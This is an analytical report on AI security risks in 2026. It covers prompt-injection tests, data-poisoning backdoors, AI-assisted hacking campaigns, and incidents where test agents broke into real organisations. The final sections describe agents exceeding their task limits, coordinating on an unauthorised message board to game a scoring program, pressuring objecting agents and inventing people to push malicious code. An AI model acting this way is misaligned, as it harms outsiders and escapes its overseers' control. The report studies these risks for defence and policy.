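In the toughest published test of late 2026, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues replaced human attackers with a team of AI agents that shared notes (*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, 2026). The team had up to 320 tries at each of 100 invented scenarios. Its goal was always to make the model take a harmless action unrelated to the user's request, such as recording a blood pressure reading while the model was booking a tutor. The researchers used harmless actions to test whether a model would follow a stranger's instruction at all, without its training against harmful acts affecting the result.

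The table shows the percentage of scenarios in which each model held out:

| Model under attack | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking, 150 tries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 tries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, up to 320 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100 | 87 | 66 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73 | 34 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11 | 3 | 1 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | 7 | 1 | 1 |
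| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (open-weight) | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Gemini 4 Argon, Google's newest model, looked invulnerable until the researchers attacked it with an equally capable model. Perfect scores, including Opus 5's in the browser, may therefore last only until someone builds a better attacking model. Kurakin and colleagues work at Google DeepMind and did not test any Claude or GPT models, so their table can't show whether Google's model is the most resistant.

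They also switched off Gemini's usual defences. In a smaller test with those defences on, a different attacking model succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash, with up to 25 tries at each. Because the scenarios also differed, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the defences.

An attacker wouldn't normally get 150 scored attempts at a stranger's mailbox. David C expects attackers to need practice and suggests that operators watch for failed commands as an early warning. However, an attacker who can buy the same product or download the same open-weight model can practise on a private copy and send the victim only the finished attack.

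Many agents also run on older or cheaper models than those at the top of these rankings. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark that included models as old as Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, reports an average attack success rate of 19.6 per cent. A bounty that Gray Swan is running for attacks on agents in commercial use may provide better evidence about finished products. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes it as the largest and most realistic challenge of its kind so far.

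### Behaviours planted in training

An attacker who poisons training data changes the model itself, so every customer receives the altered version. The attacker might publish web pages for a developer to collect, or infiltrate a contractor that supplies training examples. A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only after a trigger, such as a rare phrase. Testers struggle to find backdoors because they don't know which trigger to look for.

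For example, a paint company might plant material that makes a model recommend its brand whenever someone mentions a certain shade of blue. The model would answer other questions normally, and few users would suspect that the recommendation was an advert. A backdoor in a coding agent could do more damage by making the agent add a security weakness to any program that contains the trigger.

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, which would protect large models because they train on so much. Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other organisations tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents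 to the data. These documents trained the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 documents, but 100 were not enough. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this gave them no extra protection. For a 13-billion-weight model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text. At 0.1 per cent, a share used in earlier work, the attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same average length.

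The number of poisoned documents also mattered more than their share of the data when the team taught an existing model to switch from English to German, and when they taught an assistant to answer harmful requests that included a trigger and refuse the rest. The second backdoor would be more useful to an attacker than one that produces gibberish. But the researchers planted it through fine-tuning, the later training that turns a model into an assistant, and they say there has been less study of how practical it is for an attacker to reach that data.

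These results remove one reason for thinking that large models are safe, but they don't show that anyone could poison a commercial frontier model. The team put the documents straight into the training data, whereas an attacker would have to get them past the developer's filters. The largest model tested was small by frontier standards. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor, and commercial models go through a lot of later training. Bengio and colleagues still seem right that nobody has established how feasible secret interference is in practice.

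The attacker must also get the trigger into the model's input after release. A common phrase would reach more users, but testers would be more likely to find it by accident. A rare phrase might never appear unless the attacker supplies it, perhaps in an email that the model will read.

### Demonstrated flaws and actual losses

Prompt injection has repeatedly worked against widely used products. The best-documented cases are demonstrations by security researchers, who reported the flaws to the companies and published their findings after a fix.

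The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) describes a flaw that could have exposed a person's data after one click on a genuine Microsoft link. Microsoft fixed it, and business customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot were never exposed. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* describes another flaw, which could have let an attacker take data from services a user had connected to ChatGPT, such as Gmail. A researcher at the security company Radware told OpenAI about it in September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in mid-December. Constantin's *AI agent security* (2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026, and that their targets included Anthropic's browser agent.

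These cases prove that attackers could have taken real customers' data, but not that they did. There are signs that prompt injection is being used outside research, though. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that criminals are developing tools for these attacks. In December 2026, Alibaba Cloud promised to stop sending AI agents prompts that asked for data on the user's computer and for the agents' operating instructions. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) says the company had used the prompts to counter abuse. The episode shows that a large business was willing to use prompt injection on other people's agents, but it isn't evidence of losses to criminals.

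Some victims may not know they were attacked. A hijacked agent can send out a file and then give its user an ordinary answer, which is the behaviour that Dziemian and colleagues rewarded in their competition. The lack of documented losses is therefore weak evidence that data has not been stolen, though it is better evidence about money, because somebody usually investigates when a payment goes to the wrong account.

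### One flaw, many victims

Organisations that use different AI models can still share a weakness. Dziemian and colleagues tested the 44 attacks in their benchmark that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in their competition, on the other models. Between 44 and 81 per cent worked, depending on the model. One template, with small changes, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. Based on similar results in the 2025 competition, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* warned of correlated failures, in which one attack defeats many AI systems at about the same time.

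A shared weakness still doesn't give an attacker control of every agent at once. The attacker has to place text where each agent will read it, and each agent has different permissions. Suppose a criminal emails 10,000 companies that use mail assistants, the attack works on 1 per cent of them, and 5 per cent of those assistants can make payments. The criminal gets access to the money of five companies:

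10,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 5

The numbers are invented, but they show why a flaw in a popular model could cause many small incidents without a disaster. The result would be much worse if most assistants could make payments, or if a hijacked assistant could pass the attack on. TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* says the ChatGPT flaw allowed the attack to spread this way, by sending the instructions from one inbox to others. Neither that demonstration nor the competitions showed an attack spreading across thousands of organisations.

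Dependence on a few suppliers also makes repairs faster. When OpenAI changed ChatGPT in December 2025, customers didn't have to install anything. A backdoor in the weights would take longer to remove, because the developer would have to find it and then retrain the model or go back to an older version.

The companies between a customer and a model can also be a shared weakness. From July to November 2026, the security company Dragos sent about two million prompts containing decoy passwords and web addresses to popular AI services. According to *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026), outsiders then used some of these decoys. Dragos reported evidence that attackers had compromised providers, and that some marketplaces reselling access to models had read customers' prompts without authorisation. An intruder at such a company could collect information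 from many customers without hijacking any agents.

### Is this an ordinary security problem?

Many security engineers would say that companies can limit the damage even if a model sometimes falls for tricks. Companies already employ people who click on bad links, and they limit the harm by restricting what each person can do. David C recommends the same approach for AI. He endorses a rule from an online discussion that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. The garden centre wouldn't let a stranger delete its mail, so its assistant shouldn't be able to delete mail while it processes a stranger's email.

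Software outside the model can enforce such limits. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes FIDES, a Microsoft design based on information-flow control. Systems of this kind use ordinary code to track where each piece of information came from and to block certain actions that depend on an untrusted source. If the model misreads an untrusted email, for example, the code still blocks any payment that depends on it.

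Repeated attempts don't weaken a fixed rule, such as a ban on paying new suppliers. This makes it a different kind of protection from the filters that most published tests measure. In Anthropic's browser tests, new safeguards cut the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.5 from 8.0 to 1.4 per cent, a big improvement, but an attacker can keep trying until one gets through.

Human approval is less dependable. Dziemian and colleagues argue that agents' records of their actions are too long and complicated for users to check properly. A person who approves an action based on the agent's summary is relying on text that the attacker may have influenced. Approval works better if ordinary software displays the exact amount and recipient, and if approval requests are rare enough for people to read them.

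So the objection is right that organisations could prevent most of the serious harm without solving prompt injection. But they may not, because the restrictions remove much of what makes an agent worth buying. The Record notes that the person who proposed one remedy admitted it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". Under David C's rule, the garden centre's assistant could summarise a customer's complaint but couldn't look up the order and issue a refund. A competing vendor might sell an assistant without that restriction.

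OpenAI's decisions in December 2025 illustrate the pressure. That month, it fixed the flaw Radware had found and acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved. It also made ChatGPT's connections to mail, calendars and file storage generally available. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the Radware researcher who found the flaw called the expanded product "far more useful, convenient and powerful", but warned that it had access to sensitive personal data. Customers may not object much, because about a third of the companies in the World Economic Forum's survey had no process for checking an AI tool's security.

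David C fears that companies will repeat the history of SQL injection by adding AI to most of their software before they learn to contain it. Researchers described the attack in the 1990s, but he says it peaked around 2010, after websites had come to rely on databases that few developers had protected. Safer defaults made it rare only after a decade of break-ins and leaks.

That precedent makes it reasonable to expect frequent, costly incidents over the next few years, but it gives less reason to expect a catastrophe. SQL injection exposed a great deal of data, and society coped. Agents could do worse because they can also spend money and operate equipment. David C suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool for systems whose owners can't tolerate the risk that remains after every precaution.

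## Hackers equipped with AI and the balance between attack and defence

Hackers can use AI through a subscription or a free download, without stealing or hijacking a system. Those who rank AI-enabled attacks among the largest near-term risks argue that AI makes attacks cheaper, faster and possible for people with little skill, while the targets improve their defences too slowly. The usual reply is that defenders can use the same models. The dispute is about the offence-defence balance, meaning whether a technology helps attackers more than defenders at a given level of spending.

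The cost of an attack determines who is worth attacking. Suppose each attempted break-in takes $5,000 of a skilled criminal's time, one attempt in 20 succeeds, and a small firm would pay a ransom of $20,000. The average attempt brings in $1,000 (0.05 × $20,000), a loss of $4,000, so the criminal leaves small firms alone. If software can make the same attempt for $200, the average attempt makes a profit of $800, and small firms become targets even though they are no easier to break into. These numbers are invented, although $200 is close to the cost of some simulated attacks by AI models.

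### The stages of an attack

Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the US defence contractor, divides an attack into seven stages. An attacker who wants a furniture maker's customer records would:

1. look for computers that the company has exposed to the internet
2. get into one of them, perhaps with a stolen password
3. make sure of being able to return
4. collect more passwords from inside
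5. gain an administrator's powers
6. move to other computers on the network
7. take control of the network and copy the records

AI has helped with all of this work in tests or real attacks. Most public tests start with the attacker already inside the network, so they measure the later stages. Evidence about breaking into networks comes mainly from real attacks.

Attackers usually get in by familiar means. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* reports that, in the NCSC's annual review to August 2026, 88 per cent of incidents at large organisations began with flaws in public-facing software, phishing, misuse of valid accounts, or weaknesses in remote-access services. AI can search for exposed systems and write convincing phishing messages, so it makes each of these methods easier without requiring new techniques.

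### The simulated attacks of April and May

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. In its simplest tests, a model must break into a small, self-contained system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete the expert-level versions before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at 73 per cent of them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

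Real attacks require many such steps in a row, so AISI built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview couldn't finish a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial equipment. It got stuck on the ordinary office computers, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack the industrial equipment.

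AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10.

Both ranges were easier to attack than a well-run company's network. AISI gave the models network access at the start, included no defenders, and did not penalise actions that would trigger an alert. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once given access.

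#### How fast the ability doubles

AISI also estimates the length of the tasks that models can complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months for the best models. By February 2026, it had shortened its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months.

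The difference adds up quickly. Over a year, a doubling time of 8 months multiplies the length by 2.8, and one of 4.7 months multiplies it by 5.9:

2^(12 ÷ 8) = 2.8

2^(12 ÷ 4.7) = 5.9

Even at the faster rate, going from 16 minutes to 8 hours would take about 23 months. Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, completed all six tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were so far above the trend that AISI couldn't tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

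The estimate includes only six long tasks, and AISI has timed few humans on them, so the exact doubling time is unreliable. AISI also limits how much text a model can process per task, which makes results comparable but understates what the best models can do. Without the limit, the best models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a figure.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, takes a calmer view of the same generation of models. In *The AI Security Landscape*, it calls their performance on cyber tasks extraordinary but describes frontier capabilities as still "on trend". AISI's measurements are better evidence of whether capabilities are on trend, because AISI compared the new models with estimates it had made before testing them.

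### A network with stronger defences

AISI spent five months building a harder range, "Zero Energy", and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On December 1, 2026, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved it.

The range simulates a company that does sensitive research. It has separate corporate, management and research networks, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and software that automatically blocks suspicious activity on each computer. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that, unlike in "The Last Ones", the designers had not planted a route for the attacker to find. The models had no passwords, and their only goal was to gain an administrator's powers over the research network.

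| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated fault ended a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra early. The fastest run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

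Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) sets out the many reasons for caution that AISI published. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. No person or AI was watching the network or responding to alerts. One Windows security feature was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the computers lacked the latest software fixes. A mistake in the network's set-up let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the company's outer computers.

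That mistake makes the result weaker evidence about getting into a network. It matters less for the later stages, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on the same range. A model with a true success rate of 78 per cent would win all 12 attempts only about 5 per cent of the time, so the perfect score is good evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can usually defeat Zero Energy. The main limit is that AISI tested one small network. The result is much weaker evidence about a bank or a hospital, whose networks are larger and untidier and usually rely on cloud services.

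The absence of defenders from the test may matter most. A median run of 15 hours would give a security team time to notice an intruder, if the company had people watching overnight. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the NCSC's Peter Haigh said the test was no evidence that a model could evade a capable team. But he also thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British companies' networks on their own. Both can be true because many companies don't have such a team.

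On September 1, 2026, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach Critical for cyber risk under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Seven months earlier, it had for the first time treated a model as High, the level below Critical, for cyber risk. The framework's 2025 version used Critical for models that could, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets.

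A developer may benefit from boasting about its model's power, but this rating also had a downside for OpenAI, which limited the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. The rating covers what the model can do without those limits, so it doesn't show how much help an ordinary criminal could get from the model.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

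The best-known real case predates all of these models. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it called GTG-1002, which it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state, had used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations. The operators got the model to help by presenting the work as legitimate security testing. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation. Only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded.

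Booz Allen Hamilton calls this the first large-scale espionage campaign "conducted almost entirely by AI". That phrase describes AI's share of the actions more accurately than its share of the important decisions. A person who took only a tenth of the actions might still make most of those decisions, such as choosing the target, approving the break-in and deciding what to steal.

Outside researchers also had doubts because Anthropic did not publish the technical traces, such as the attackers' internet addresses, that other security teams would need to look for the same intruders. Without them, nobody else could check the account properly. Some researchers questioned whether attackers could get so much more from the model than its ordinary users did. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that its model is capable and that the company catches people who misuse it.

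According to its report, Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up, for example by claiming to have passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results. The case is reasonable evidence that a state-backed group found AI useful in 2025, but weak evidence that AI could replace skilled hackers at the time.

### Attacks with ARTEX in 2026

By late 2026, the evidence came from the FBI as well as from one company. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) describes a free tool that connects AI models to ordinary hacking software. A developer released it in July, supposedly for authorised security tests, and criminals and spies were using it by August. The operator states a goal in everyday language, and AI agents do most of the remaining work. The FBI says that the tool lets people with minimal technical expertise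 attack several organisations at once, and that some intruders gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target.

The developer withdrew ARTEX in October, but copies are still available. In early November, researchers could see more than 1,600 installations on the internet. The true number is probably much higher.

iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* gathers figures for some of the attacks:

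| Attackers | Targets | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| Storm-0940, a group aligned with China | More than 2,250 customer systems, reached through a software supplier | At least 162 compromised |
| Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group | More than 200 organisations in 14 countries | At least 9 compromised |
| A South Korean gang | More than 90 organisations | About 8.2 million records stolen |
| A Chinese-speaking attacker | Three South Korean banks | Personal data of about 67,000 people exposed |

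In the first two cases, the known success rates are about 7 and 4.5 per cent. The FBI said that the compromise in the first case "enabled access" to the 2,250 systems, which suggests a higher rate, but the attackers may not have used that access on every system. Low success rates do little to deter attackers if they lose almost nothing with each failure.

ARTEX seems to increase the number of attacks more than their sophistication. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency says such tools let attackers operate faster and against more organisations, but don't change their methods or the flaws they exploit (Zurier, 2026, *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*). IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that the NCSC takes the same view. The NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but says the tools don't give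 attackers any capability that ordinary tools lack.

This supports the claim that AI makes attacks cheaper, faster and easier to carry out, but how much extra harm results is uncertain. Storm-0940 and Vapor Panda could presumably have attacked some of their targets without ARTEX. The South Korean gang might not have been able to attack 90 organisations without it, although the gang may already have had some skill, given that it stole 8.2 million records. Nobody has published an estimate of how many of these break-ins would have happened anyway.

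It can also be difficult to tell whether attackers used AI. In November 2026, a cyberattack disrupted online services at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham said AI tools appeared to have enabled it. The government hasn't identified the tools, and the investigation isn't finished. The department kept paying benefits and pensions, and has found no evidence that customers' data was lost.

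The FBI says most attackers who use ARTEX have chosen cheap models from Chinese developers instead of the most capable ones. Real attacks in 2026 therefore mostly involve mediocre models and weak targets, unlike the most alarming test, which involved an excellent model and a hardened target. But attackers could soon have models as capable as the one in that test. Haigh cites AISI's estimate that open-weight models are four to six months behind the frontier and expects them to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027. A criminal who downloads such a model won't face OpenAI's safeguards.

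### What national security practitioners expect

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked optional questions about cybersecurity in their survey, which 42 of the 111 respondents answered. These respondents rated five ways attackers might use AI. 52 per cent called AI-assisted discovery and weaponisation of software flaws a critical risk, and 90 per cent called it critical or high. AI-assisted manipulation of people came second, with 35 per cent calling it critical. Only 23 per cent gave that rating to new attack techniques.

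The respondents were more worried about the speed and number of attacks. Seventy per cent put attacks that move faster than defenders can respond among their top three challenges, 68 per cent chose the lower barrier for unskilled attackers, and 57 per cent chose the volume of attacks. One wrote that AI systems wouldn't break security but would be "highly efficient at finding and exploiting the gaps endemic to most organizations". The survey closed in July, before criminals began using ARTEX, so the attacks that followed modestly support these respondents' judgement.

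They were also optimistic about defence. Eighty-eight per cent expected AI to improve it significantly or transform it, and 81 per cent thought that all the defensive abilities on the list were very likely to improve within five years. Yet 57 per cent expected AI to shift the balance towards attackers in the near term. These views are consistent, because defenders may improve a great deal while attackers improve more.

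The 57 per cent represents about 24 of the 42 people who chose to answer these questions. Even if the 42 had been a random sample, the margin of error would be about 15 percentage points either way. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues call the group mostly cybersecurity experts, but only about 18 people in the whole survey named cybersecurity as an area of expertise. The answers are a useful record of what informed officials worry about, but they are too few to settle whether AI helps attackers or defenders more.

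### What defenders can do with the same models

Defenders have some advantages over attackers. A software company can examine its own source code before release, without having to hide. When it finds a flaw, one fix can protect every customer who installs it, whereas an attacker who finds the same flaw must still break into each victim separately.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak are meant to give defenders a head start by offering a selected group of them cyber abilities that the public can't use. If those defenders find the flaws in widely used software before similar models reach criminals, the criminals will have less to exploit. But a gap of four to six months between the best models and free ones leaves little time for such a large repair job.

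Over two weeks, AISI staff used several frontier models to look for flaws in a test copy of AISI's research platform. AISI says they found and fixed several real problems, including a previously unnoticed one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. This is direct evidence that models can help a competent team, but AISI has unusual expertise and the trial covered only one platform. In May, AISI also noted that other defenders were reporting significant advances in finding flaws by using recent models.

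Finding flaws helps only if someone fixes them. Imagine a program with 100 flaws. Without AI, defenders find 30 per cent of them before release, and attackers later find 30 per cent of whatever remains. With AI, both sides find 90 per cent. The table shows how many flaws the attackers end up with:

| | Defenders fix every flaw they find | Defenders fix half of them |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 21 | about 26 |
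| With AI | 9 | about 50 |

The same technology cuts the number of flaws left for attackers to exploit by more than half in the first column and almost doubles it in the second. In this example, AI leaves defenders better off only if they fix more than 83 per cent of the flaws they find. The model is crude, since it treats all flaws as equal and assumes that each side's discoveries are independent. If both sides used the same model and it found the same flaws, attackers would have none left to exploit if defenders fixed everything, but 45 if defenders fixed only half, so defenders would still need to fix what they found.

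### The transition and the long run

The long run could favour defenders because developers can use AI to check new software before anyone depends on it. The transition is harder for defenders because the world already runs on old software that nobody has checked this way. Attackers can start searching that software for flaws as soon as they have a capable model, while defenders have to find the flaws, write fixes, make sure the fixes don't break anything, and persuade customers to install them.

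Even when a fix exists, attackers can gain the advantage if they exploit the flaw before defenders install the fix. Suppose attackers need ten days to work out from a published fix how to exploit the flaw, and a company takes seven days to install it. The company is safe, but if AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, it is exposed for six days even though it is no slower than before. This is why Haigh now advises organisations to fix flaws within hours instead of days.

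Many can't do so. ITPro notes that energy companies and other critical industries rely on old systems that weren't designed to connect to the internet and may be difficult to update or unable to support modern protections. A hospital has a similar problem if it can't take a scanner out of use whenever the manufacturer issues a fix. Haigh advises owners to replace systems they can't update or monitor, or to take them offline, but this is expensive and sometimes impossible for a service that has to keep running.

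A large bank can pay for a round-the-clock security team and may get early access to the best models, while a rural water company may have one overworked technician. Respondents to the national security survey named water, rural power and municipal systems as the highest-risk targets, ahead of well-resourced companies. Some hoped that AI would help these organisations by taking over routine security work. It could, but the organisations that most need this help are likely to get it last, because somebody has to buy the tool, give it access and act on what it finds.

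Large companies can't ignore this gap, because they depend on small ones. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that ARTEX is particularly good at finding neglected systems, such as websites for suppliers and old services that few people still use. It can also map which organisations trust each other, break into a weaker supplier and continue from there into a richer target. Its noisy traffic may trigger alerts, but it works so fast that defenders have little time to respond. A supplier with nobody on duty would probably learn of the attack only after it was over.

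## Break-ins by AI agents that no hacker directed

A criminal who uses ARTEX still chooses the victims. But in July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each discovered that agents they were testing had attacked real outsiders without anyone telling them to. The victims faced the same kind of harm that hackers cause. Whether these incidents count as losses to hackers depends on how one distinguishes hacking from loss of control.

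### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for download, announced on July 16 that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its live infrastructure over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. The company didn't know which model was behind it, but thought the attacker might have used a jailbroken commercial model or an open-weight one. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried out the intrusion during a test.

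The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures skill at hacking. In each task, an agent must use a specified flaw to break into software and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI had switched off its usual filters to see what the models could do, and it meant to keep the agents away from the internet and one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the set included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some of these were probably impossible.

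OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on these tasks. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them had set up and used an unauthorised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells to the public.

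Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' written reasoning, found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the scoring program. Hugging Face had concluded that they were trying to steal the answers to the test. But within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without breaking into anything. They then assumed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the flags. OpenAI's version of the program made no such check, so the intrusion couldn't have improved their scores.

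Many agents noted that the attack was outside their task, and a few refused to take part. Others dropped their objections under pressure from the group. One wrote that it shouldn't harm real systems without authorisation, and paused. When another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first treated this as permission and carried on.

OpenAI's technical report says the agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single server to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. They also copied some private data into public datasets. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's later reconstruction, which found that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared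 to be related to the test. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets.

These accounts of the damage come from the two companies, because OpenAI's agreement with Wijk and colleagues excluded the extent of the break-in. The investigators worked at OpenAI for six days, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and admit that it made mistakes. The number of agents is fairly reliable because it comes directly from the messages. The account of the agents' motives is less certain, although they discussed the scoring program so often that those discussions would be hard to dismiss.

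#### The warnings OpenAI missed

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several chances OpenAI had to prevent the attack. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On June 27, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but they decided not to stop it. On July 5, they found that agents had gained administrator privileges on an internal service. They took the service offline and fixed the faults they knew about. The tests resumed on July 7, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

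OpenAI stopped the tests only after an alert on July 19, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. The alert concerned a separate attack on OpenAI's own systems. By then, agents had gained full control of a research cluster, a group of linked computers that ran test environments. OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. If so, the agents' behaviour was detectable, and OpenAI missed it mainly because of where it chose to look.

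### What Anthropic and AISI found

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations in six of those runs. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that provided the test environment, left them connected to the internet.

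| Model | What happened | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, four runs | Attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data | Identified the system as real but continued |
| Mythos 5, one run | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used a security company's stolen credentials | Concluded that it was still in a simulation |
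| Internal research model, one run | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped |

Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. The models had used basic methods, such as guessing weak passwords. These cases show that an agent without exceptional hacking skill can break into a real company by mistake, and that the company may not find out unless someone tells it.

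AISI's case began with an alert on July 28 about unusual data leaving one of its test systems. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovery and found no resulting harm in the outside world.

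AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters. Errors in some prompts also made the task seem impossible to complete within its limits. But agents misbehaved even in some runs with correct instructions, so these errors can't fully explain it.

The rates differ too much for either to serve as a general estimate. Anthropic found break-ins in about one run in 23,500. AISI's figures imply unauthorised actions in 9 of 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21 per cent), but AISI counted failed attempts as well as successes. One agent also left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, so AISI's runs were not independent.

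### Were these cyberattacks or failures of control?

If incidents are classified by what happened to the victim, all the successful intrusions were cyber incidents, because the harm came through unauthorised access to computers. Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt servers and replaced stolen credentials, as it would have after an attack by a criminal. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* takes a similar view, arguing that only the attacker's speed and autonomy were new. It makes little difference to a company's defenders whether the next agent belongs to a gang or to a careless laboratory.

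Schneier on Security goes further and asks why US authorities haven't charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. It compares the case to the Morris worm, a 1988 experiment that spread across the early internet. A prosecutor would have difficulty proving intent. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

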